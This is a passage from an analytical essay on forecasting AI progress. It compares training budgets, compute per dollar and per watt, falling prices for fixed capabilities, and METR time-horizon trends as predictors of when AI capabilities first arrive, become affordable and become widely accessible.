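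In practice, the drop from 5× to 1.49× would be more gradual, at a pace that depends on which kind of spending stops growing. Suppose a company has tripled its spending on chips every year and then holds it constant. If it retires no chips, each year's purchases add to its stock, and its total compute grows about 2.2× in the first year, 1.8× in the second and 1.7× in the third. Epoch AI similarly says that constant spending would keep enlarging the industry's stock of chips for years.

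A developer can also make its final run larger without spending more, by giving that run a bigger share of its compute. Doubling the share is realistic and would have the same effect as about 21 months of falling chip prices. At OpenAI's 2024 split between research and the final run, moving all research computing into one run would make it ten times larger, which equals almost six years of falling prices. No developer would go that far, because it needs experiments to work out how to train the model.

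## First arrival, affordable use and wide access are different events

The size of the largest training budget helps forecasters estimate when the first system with a given capability will arrive. People other than its developer often care more about when such a system can do an hour of work for less than a person's hourly wage, and when many people can build or run one themselves. These events can be years apart. The nanochat project matched GPT-2 seven years after GPT-2's release, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Two people who had forecast "GPT-2-level AI" for 2019 and for 2026 could therefore both have been right, if the first meant the earliest such system and the second meant one that many people could afford to build.

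Published forecasts also predict the dates of different events, often without specifying which. Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* tracks the leading company's chips, so it is relevant to first arrival. Moravec set a limit of $1,000 for the computer inside each robot, so his forecast is for cheap, mass-produced machines. The table lists the measures that most affect the date of each event.

| Event | What has to be true | Measures that decide the date |
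|---|---|---|
| First arrival | One developer can pay for the training run | Largest training budget and algorithmic progress |
| Affordable use | An hour of the system's work costs less than a worker's | Price of a fixed capability, including compute per dollar |
| Wide access to building | A small budget pays for the training run | Compute per dollar and algorithmic progress |
| Wide access to running | Ordinary users can rent the system or run it at home | Price, memory and power of ordinary hardware, and the developer's decision to release it |

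### Why cheaper training helps both large and small developers

Pilz and colleagues join the two conversions described earlier, from dollars to compute and from compute to performance, into one function:

*p* = *f*_c(*i*) = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*))

A curve can show how much performance a given investment buys. Better chips or algorithms raise the whole curve, so a given level of performance takes less money (the access effect) and a given amount of money buys more performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That made the task affordable for almost anyone, while the same progress let large companies train much better models.

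Suppose a capability would cost $2 billion to train today. A large developer can spend $500 million on a run, a small developer $5 million and a hobbyist $5,000. If compute per dollar grows 1.49× a year and better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of 3 each year, training costs fall by a factor of 4.47 a year. Each can then afford the run after ln($2 billion / budget) / ln(4.47) years.

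| Developer | Budget today | Wait if all budgets stay fixed | Wait if only the large budget grows, by 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $500 million | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| Small | $5 million | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Hobbyist | $5,000 | 8.6 years | 8.6 years |

Faster spending by the large developer brings first arrival forward by five months but doesn't change the date of affordable use or wide access. When the small developer finally trains the model, the large one can still afford 100 times as much compute, or 15,000 times as much if its budget has been growing. It has probably moved on to capabilities that the small developer can't reach.

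The large developer's lead shrinks only if extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a large budget gains almost nothing by improving on them, and small developers catch up.

The four-year wait is based on the assumption that everyone learns of new methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and that several large companies design their own chips. Keeping methods secret and designing chips in-house both make small developers wait longer.

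But a hobbyist does not have to train the model. Developers sell access over the internet, and some publish a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to download. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance. That lag is much shorter than the 8.6 years in the example, but it depends on developers' decisions to release their models, which trends in computing cannot predict. Forecasts of misuse therefore need separate estimates of when many people will be able to build a dangerous model and when they will be able to run one.

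### The price of a fixed capability

Affordable use depends on the cost of running a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three co-authors measured how fast that cost falls at a constant level of ability. They recovered past prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, for April 2024 to October 2025. Models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. The researchers multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted the equation

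ln(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *β*₂ × *t*

where *s* is the model's score and *t* is time. The second term accounts for better models costing more, so *β*₂ is the yearly change in the price of a constant score.

The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and on a set of competition mathematics problems. These figures are for frontier models, meaning those for which no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price. Across all models, the yearly factor was almost half as large. The data included 138 prices from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software. Those 21 prices are too few to rule out the possibility of no progress.

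Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a faster price decline of 13× a year. Their method, developed at Epoch AI, finds the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks of science, mathematics and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold reduction.

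Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices initially fall 75× a year, slowing to 4.7× two years later. Gundlach's team found a similar split on GPQA Diamond, with prices falling 31× a year for the highest scores and 1.7× for the lowest. A single average rate is therefore probably too slow for a capability that has just appeared and too fast for an old one.

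Chips account for only a small part of this. Compute per dollar grows about 1.49× a year, which on a logarithmic scale is 15% to 25% of a fall of 5 to 13×. The rest comes from the other two factors in the price:

price per task = operations per task × cost per operation × markup

Developers reduce the first factor partly through distillation. Competition reduces the markup, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. Gundlach's team tried to remove this effect by looking only at open models, which should sell near cost because any company can host them. After they also removed hardware improvements, the remaining fall in price was about 3× a year. That is the safest figure for technical progress in running models, because a markup can disappear only once and, as a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, some developers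 may be selling at a loss.

A price index for the whole market shows a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a single scale of ability fitted to 64 benchmarks. At constant quality, the price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7× annually, from January 2025 to July 2026. The faster estimates follow only the cheapest models at each level of ability. Existing models' prices fell only about 7% a year, so almost all of the savings went to customers who switched to new models.

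Zhu also tested whether leaked test questions could distort the result. Removing six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged but greatly reduced the measured price decline under two of three statistical treatments. Leaks could also exaggerate the estimates of faster decline if cheap models score well on questions that were in their training data.

### When a system costs more than the worker

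Suppose that a new system does an hour's worth of human work for *c* dollars, the human wage is *w*, and the price of this capability falls by a factor *r* each year. The time from first arrival to affordable use is

lag = ln(*c* / *w*) / ln(*r*)

For a system that costs 100 times as much as the worker, the choice of price series changes the lag by almost ten years:

| Price series | Fall per year | Lag |
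|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.49× | 11.5 years |
| Zhu, tokens across the market | 1.7× | 9.0 years |
| *The Price of Progress*, frontier models | 5–10× | 2.0–2.9 years |
| Roodman and Bye, cheapest models | 13× | 1.8 years |

Forecasters who assume that AI gets cheaper only as chips do will expect a long period in which human-level AI exists but few can afford it, while those who use the frontier price series will expect a short one. The frontier series is the better guide for someone free to switch models, although the evidence behind it comes mostly from exam questions and puzzles.

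Real jobs involve longer tasks. Companies increasingly give these to AI agents, which work through many steps without help. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord calculated what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He used a chart from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, showing how a model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) grows as more is spent on computing. Each model's time horizon eventually stops growing, however much is spent. People cost about the same per hour on long tasks as on short ones, at best $120 for the software engineers in the chart.

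Ord first found the point on each model's curve where an hour of work is cheapest. The cost there ranges from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, all well below the human engineer's rate. The cost rises steeply near the limit of a model's ability, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the longer task costs about 25 times as much in total. At its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 costs $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate, and fails half the time.

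This is a clear case of first arrival without affordable use, but the gap probably didn't last long. If the price of o3's ability fell from $350 by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it would match the engineer's $120 within six to eight months. If the owner also had to pay for one failed attempt per success, the cost would start at $700 and the wait would be nine to thirteen months. With cheaper chips alone, even the $350 price would take 2.7 years to fall to $120.

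Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, and concluded that practical use would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. If the hourly cost at the frontier tripled every year while the price of any fixed capability fell tenfold, each year's new abilities would take almost six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Affordable AI would then advance about two thirds as fast as the frontier.

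Ord called the evidence for rising costs moderate, which seems generous. His chart includes only a few models, and he did not plot their costs against release dates. The prices for o3 and GPT-5, which account for much of the pattern, appear to be estimates based on an older and more expensive model. The method may also overstate hourly costs. A time horizon depends on results for tasks of many lengths, so part of the budget that raises it may go to tasks much longer than the horizon. Dividing that budget by the horizon would then make an hour of work look too expensive. Ord's curves are better evidence that pushing one model to its limit is expensive than that hourly costs rise with each generation.

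A rising bill is also weak evidence, because a bill is price times quantity. The business school IMD (2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after a coding agent spread to 5,000 engineers. Gundlach's team found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Buyers were getting more or better work for the money.

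This evidence doesn't show whether the cost of each job an agent finishes is falling. Zhu looked for a fall and could not establish one, but applied token counts measured once, in mid-2026, to every earlier month. Zhu's data also covered only 14 of the 87 frontier models in Epoch AI's study, so they can't refute that study's result.

Cheaper computing does not reduce the additional cost of checking the work. If an engineer paid $120 an hour needs ten minutes to check an agent's answer, each check costs $20. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so checking adds $40 to each finished task even if the computing is free. The agent still saves money on a task that would take the engineer an hour, but it would save nothing if each check took half an hour.

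### A forecast that requires cheap operation

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives one of the lowest estimates by anyone working in the field. Ted Sanders was at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They set that cost at $25 an hour, including any robot body and a share of the training cost, and required the systems to be in use at large scale.

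Their list of things that would not count includes AIs with human-level intelligence that advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, if they need outsized computing resources. It also includes robots that can do most human labor but cost too much to replace low-paid workers. Many people would say that AGI had arrived in either case.

The forecast multiplies ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeed:

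| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not stop progress | 70% |
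| Pandemics do not stop progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not stop progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The probability depends heavily on which event is being forecast. Setting the steps for running costs, robots and production to 100% raises the result from 0.4% to 9%. The invention of the algorithms alone has a probability of 60%, so two forecasters could give 60% and 0.4% while agreeing on every number in the table. Cheap operation is the least likely step, but making it certain would raise the total only to 2.5%, so the forecast does not depend on cost alone.

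Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the 16% on the assumptions that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient and energy-efficient than the brain, and that it would improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. A 100-fold improvement over that period is growth of 36% a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for compute per dollar. The assumed limit therefore looks slightly pessimistic, but it has roughly held over the first three years.

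The other assumption is that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15. At the average chip price of late 2025, spread over five years, 10^20 FLOP/s costs about $26,000 an hour, a thousand times too much to pass the $25 test, while 10^15 FLOP/s costs 26 cents an hour and passes easily. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this uncertainty by giving an 80% chance that AGI needs between 10^16 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

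The brain-based figure has turned out far too high for the work that AI can already do. Even o3, which at its cheapest cost $40 for each hour of human work, used at most $40 of computing. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, $40 buys 13 to 27 hours on an H100 chip, equivalent to at most 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s over the hour of human work. This is over 3,000 times less than the lower brain-based figure. By 2025, several agents in Ord's data also cost less than the $25 limit on some software tasks. The comparison is weak evidence about tasks that AI cannot yet do, which may need far more computing.

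Their requirement that AI handle nearly all tasks still excludes today's systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees. For jobs like these, the main obstacle is the quality of the work, which a lower price would not fix.

The production step has looked easier since 2023, at least for cheap models. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which factories cut chips, and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that, by an upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run at once if they use cheap models. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×,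 because newer chips are better suited to this work than their raw speed would indicate. But an agent on a cheap model cannot replace a skilled worker, and running that many copies of the best models would take far more chips.

Cost matters much less for work that needs doing only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this for the most extreme risks, since an AI that could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity would be dangerous at almost any hourly price. They left such cases out because they understood the contest to be about AI that does ordinary work in bulk. The relevant date for forecasting that kind of danger is when such an AI first arrives, and the largest training budget is a better guide to that date than the price of an hour's work.

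## Which measure has tracked AI capability best

Past progress in AI can show whether the largest training budget predicts when an ability will first arrive better than compute per dollar or compute per watt does. Most periods can't settle this, because quantities that grow exponentially all form straight lines on a logarithmic chart. Suppose an ability doubles every year while compute per dollar grows 1.49× a year and training compute grows 5×. A forecaster can fit the ability perfectly to either measure by choosing a different slope, so a good fit is no evidence for one over the other.

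On the available evidence, training compute tracked AI capability better than compute per dollar or compute per watt until about 2024. Since then, AI has improved faster than growth in training compute can explain. A fair test of the measures needs periods when they diverged, or models that use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. It also needs a consistent scale of ability, which is hard to find.

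### The stall of 1960 to 1990

The doubling times behind Moravec's forecast imply that computing power per dollar grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. But *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for the whole period, which Moravec compares to an insect's brainpower.

His explanation is that AI researchers worked on progressively cheaper machines. Generous US defense funding gave them access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but they had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Many more researchers had a computer, but each program got little more computing power than before.

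These figures are not exactly consistent. From 1965 to 1987, computing per dollar grew almost 5,000-fold at Moravec's rates, while the price of a typical AI machine fell 1,000-fold. The machines should therefore have become about five times faster, which is still very little growth compared with the fall in prices.

Around 1990 the budgets stopped shrinking, and AI programs began to benefit from cheaper computing. Personal computers provided 10 MIPS by 1993 and over 100 by 1997. According to Moravec, a program can follow a white line at 1 MIPS but needs about 100 to follow a road. Text-reading programs of the late 1980s ran at 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Later programs, running at over 100 MIPS, could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

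Chess was the main exception to the stall. Large computer companies wanted the prestige of a champion program, so chess programmers kept access to big machines and custom chips. The best programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is roughly 270 rating points for each tenfold increase, although some of the gain came from better ideas and stored opening moves.

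Chess programmers and robot builders faced the same computer prices in the same years, so compute per dollar can't explain why chess advanced steadily and robotics did not. The difference seems to have come from how much computing each program used. Total computing across the field is a poor guide too, because it grew as more researchers got machines.

All this comes from one account, which Moravec wrote afterward with prices rounded to the nearest power of ten. Chess had a rating system, but the rest of AI had no common scale, so the stall in ability is partly his judgment. Chess also turns computing into skill unusually well, since a program that examines more moves plays better without any new ideas. Funders may have cut budgets because results were disappointing, which would reverse cause and effect. Research also continued, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams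 popularized backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks. The stall is good evidence that cheaper computing does little for programs that never receive it, but weaker evidence that bigger budgets would have produced modern AI decades earlier.

### Training compute since 2010

After 2010 the measures diverged in the other direction. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 (1.5× a year), close to the pace at which chips improved, and about every six months afterward (4× a year). The researchers also identified a separate group of very large company models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of their time.

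Setting this period beside the stall gives the clearest comparison of the measures:

| | 1960–1990 | 2010–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 100,000× (47% a year) | 30× (33% a year) |
| Compute per watt | 1,000,000× (59% a year) | 200× (55% a year) |
| Computing used by AI programs | Roughly flat | 17,000,000× (4× a year) |

The figures for 1960–1990 use Moravec's doubling times and Koomey's law. Those for 2010–2022 use Epoch AI's older price series, the efficiency of Nvidia's fastest chips and the 4× rate for training compute.

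Compute per dollar and compute per watt both grew faster during the stall than during the years when AI learned to recognize images, beat the best Go players and write fluent text. A forecaster who relied on either would have expected more progress in the earlier period. Spending alone would also have misled forecasters, because AI did not get worse as its machines became a thousand times cheaper. Total compute, which is spending multiplied by compute per dollar, fits both periods.

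If budgets had stayed at their 2010 level, the 17-million-fold increase in training compute would have taken 58 years, with compute per dollar growing 33% a year. Better algorithms would have made up for some of the missing compute, and the internet supplied training data that nobody had in 1980, so training compute doesn't explain all of the difference between the periods. But neither compute per dollar nor compute per watt is likely to explain more of it.

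Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso measured the link more precisely in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They collected data on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. (Moravec had suspected that oil exploration was another field that kept its large machines.) Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. The relationship they found was roughly

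performance = *a* + *b* × ln(computing power)

so each further step of improvement required multiplying the computing power again. If AI training followed the same rule, the growth in training compute from 2010 to 2022 would have brought about five times as much improvement as the growth in compute per dollar alone, since ln(17,000,000) is about 16.6 and ln(30) is 3.4.

The upper end of that range probably overstates hardware's contribution. Programmers also learned more each year, and a statistical fit can easily attribute the resulting software improvements to computing power.

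### Time horizons and training compute

Comparing individual models gives a more direct test, and METR's time horizons are the usual measure of ability. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

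Success rates fall gradually around that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted these time horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Time horizons were about five times as long for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 5× a year, this slope implies that time horizons grow 3.1× a year, close to METR's original trend.

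The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. Compute explained 73% of the variation between models, less than release date did. Among the four GPT models in the post's data, the fit was much tighter, but the effect of a tenfold increase in compute fell from 5× to 3.2×.

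One commenter noted that METR had chosen models near the frontier, which partly explains why release dates tracked capability so well. Frontier models of the same age tend to have similar amounts of compute, so a sample with models of many sizes would probably show a stronger link between compute and capability.

Later models have not followed the post's line. Its slope puts tasks of two and a half months at 10^31 FLOP, which implies about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a 27-hour task if those months are calendar time. That is over 40 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Yet public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Even if an undisclosed model had continued the 5× trend from Grok 4, it would have used only about a fifth of the compute the line implies.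 The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, but the gap is large.

### The same methods at different sizes

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares models within a family to remove the effect of newer algorithms. Meta's Llama 3.1 models come in several sizes but share training methods, as do Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. If compute matters in its own right, larger models in each family should complete longer tasks.

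A single slope for both families and all the benchmarks explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, which covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute. The gains leveled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, perhaps partly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size fell as the models grew. That ratio has probably changed less in the models behind METR's trend. Adjusting for the difference raised the share explained to 95%.

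The estimated slope was 0.454, so with fixed algorithms, a tenfold increase in training compute lets a model complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. This is the best available estimate of the effect of compute alone. The forum post's larger figure of 5× also includes algorithmic progress over the same period.

The evidence is still thin. It covers only two families of models, and most of the time horizons are inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama results come from METR's own tasks but were measured less carefully than usual.

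The paper then builds a forecasting rule in three steps. The time horizon depends on effective compute:

growth of time horizon = *ε* × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

where growth is on a logarithmic scale and *ε* is the slope. Algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute, and settles at a constant multiple *k* of their growth:

growth of algorithms = *k* × growth of experimental compute

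If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research computing, the two combine:

growth of time horizon = *ε* × (1 + *k*) × growth of research computing

Halving the growth of computing therefore halves the growth of time horizons. At OpenAI, both had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. The rule implies that if the company's computing had grown only as fast as compute per dollar does now, time horizons would have doubled about every 21 months, instead of the seven months that METR observed. If it had grown only as fast as compute per watt, at 1.4× a year, they would have doubled every 25 months.

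The paper applies the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would then be able to do tasks that take a person a month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models would be further from that level when the slowdown began. Allowing for the leveling-off at the top of the data lengthens the delays. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay rises from two years to seven.

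These dates depend on the assumption that compute, not labor, limits algorithmic progress. According to the paper, this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without more chips. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%. But millions of automated researchers would be a much larger change in labor than any in the data.

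The same model estimates past algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. At the central estimate, better algorithms and more training compute contributed about equally to the growth of time horizons.

### Progress faster than compute

The strongest evidence against relying on training compute comes from the past two years. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning (practice on problems, with rewards for good answers) to work through a problem before replying. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Over the same period, its trend for training compute has stayed at 5× growth a year.

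That compute trend is a single line fitted to all the years since 2020, so it could hide a recent change, but the known cases don't suggest a hidden acceleration. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps in ability, even though progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before.

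METR's time horizons also began growing faster. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend (METR, 2026). The last row of the table gives the estimate from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023–2025 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024–2025 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10× |

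If time horizons still grew at the same rate as a developer's computing, growth of 10× a year would require ten times as much computing every year. OpenAI plans to triple its spending on computing in 2026, which would buy less than five times as much computing at the current trend in chip prices. Similarly, under the Llama and Qwen slope, with training compute growing 5× a year, algorithms would have to improve more than 30× a year to produce the observed growth, compared with the paper's earlier estimate of 3.5×.

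*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, argues that developers made this extra progress at almost no added cost. After two years of faster growth, time horizons were about ten times longer than the old trend implied, while computing costs had grown no faster than before. The post concludes that AI capability depends less on compute than people had thought.

The post also explains why the effect might be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training, so developers could multiply its compute many times without raising the total much. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post predicted that this would slow progress in 2026 or 2027, but the November 2026 figure shows no clear slowdown yet.

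If this explanation is right, compute still mattered, but the usual measure obscured its effect by adding a small, fast-growing part of training to a large, slower-growing one. Counting FLOP may also understate the effort put into reinforcement learning. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* calculated that a large model generating practice answers might use about 12% of its chips' peak speed, compared with about 40% in ordinary training, because the chips spend most of their time fetching data from memory. A developer could therefore use as much chip time for practice as for the rest of training and record far fewer FLOP. In that case, money spent would be a better measure of effort. Training compute also leaves out the computing that reasoning models use when they answer, which may account for some of their improvement.

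The cause of faster progress in Anthropic's models is disputed and hard to identify. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research.

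The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. The 2024 jump in Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models made a similar jump a year later. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Large-scale training in reasoning could explain both jumps, with Anthropic adopting it later. AI research assistants were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first jump.

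The simpler explanation fits the public scores well, but METR saw internal evidence that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In both accounts, progress sped up because of changes in how developers did research or trained their models. Neither relies on a sudden increase in the growth of compute.

### How much of the speed-up is real

A change in the trend could also come from the measurement scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units that represent the same amount of progress at every level. A gain of 14 points or a tenfold longer task may represent more progress at one level than at another, so any claim that AI progress has sped up depends on the measure.

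Fithian (2026) found a distortion of this kind in METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

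GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached one hour in early 2025. Models crossed the easy stretch of the scale between those two horizons just when METR's trend first sped up, so some of that acceleration is probably an artifact. The later rise from one hour to 27 hours needs another explanation, because difficulty increases more evenly on that part of the scale.

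Other checks support the rate of growth more than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the rest.

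Nostalgebraist's comparison of companies is also evidence against the idea that the scale of Epoch AI's index is distorted. If the index exaggerated gains above a certain score, Anthropic's progress should have appeared to speed up when its models passed that score. Its models were close behind OpenAI's in 2024, but their jump came a year later.

AI may be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

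METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, so they suit reinforcement learning well. Part of the recent acceleration may therefore be specific to such tasks. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether progress in ordinary work follows compute more closely.

### Hardware or software

The recent speed-up revives an older dispute about whether hardware or software drives AI. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should focus mostly on hardware, because computing power has grown by many powers of ten while the number of people working on AI and its software has grown by only a few. He also pointed to experiments that run old and new programs on old and new machines, and to events such as the arrival of GPUs that researchers could program for general use. In his view, these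 tend to show that hardware contributes more, especially since better hardware makes some software advances possible.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a constant number of researchers still steadily produces new algorithms, so slow growth in labor does not mean that software contributed little. She also asked whether any plausible amount of computing power would let the simple chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3, or let older search methods match AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

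Old chess engines still run on new computers, so the gains from software and hardware can be measured separately. Christiano used Hippke's results to compare Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later engine. With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 by spending about a fiftieth as much on computing. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have spent far less than a thousandth as much. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for at most 36% of the combined saving.

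The result reverses at a higher level of play. Software matters much more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs can hardly reach it on any amount of hardware. The conclusion drawn from the same engines and machines therefore depends on the performance level the experimenter chooses.

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested a way to reconcile the two sides. Each algorithm improves with more computing within a certain range, beyond which extra computing is mostly wasted. New algorithms are often only a little better than old ones on small machines, but they keep improving on much larger ones. The transformer is an example, since its advantage over older language models grew with scale.

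If this is right, no fixed percentage can divide progress between hardware and software, because each increases the value of the other. More computing would have done little for a 1960s chatbot, and the transformer would have been of little use on a 1 MIPS machine. Shulman's case for following compute holds as long as researchers keep finding algorithms that can use it. From about 2010 to 2024, they found them regularly enough for training compute to work as a single measure of hardware and software progress, until the arrival of reasoning models disrupted that pattern.

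The chess experiment also separates affordable use from first arrival, two of the events in the previous section. Compute per dollar explains most of the fall in the cost of repeating a 1995 result, but reaching a new standard of play depends on software and on how much computing one program can get.

### The missing test of compute per watt

Almost nobody has tested how well compute per watt tracks AI progress. None of the studies above includes it as a separate explanation, and Epoch AI's dashboard of main trends omits it. Compute per watt has grown steadily since 2010, at a rate fairly close to that of compute per dollar, so the two would be hard to distinguish statistically.

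The best evidence is the stall between 1960 and 1990, when AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS while energy efficiency improved about a millionfold. This counts against compute per watt as a general guide, but AI research wasn't short of electricity in those years, so the stall can't show what happens when power is the limit. A proper test would need a leading developer that could afford more chips but had a fixed power supply for several years. OpenAI doesn't provide that test, because its power supply grew ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

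## Bio Anchors, a forecast that multiplies spending, price and algorithms

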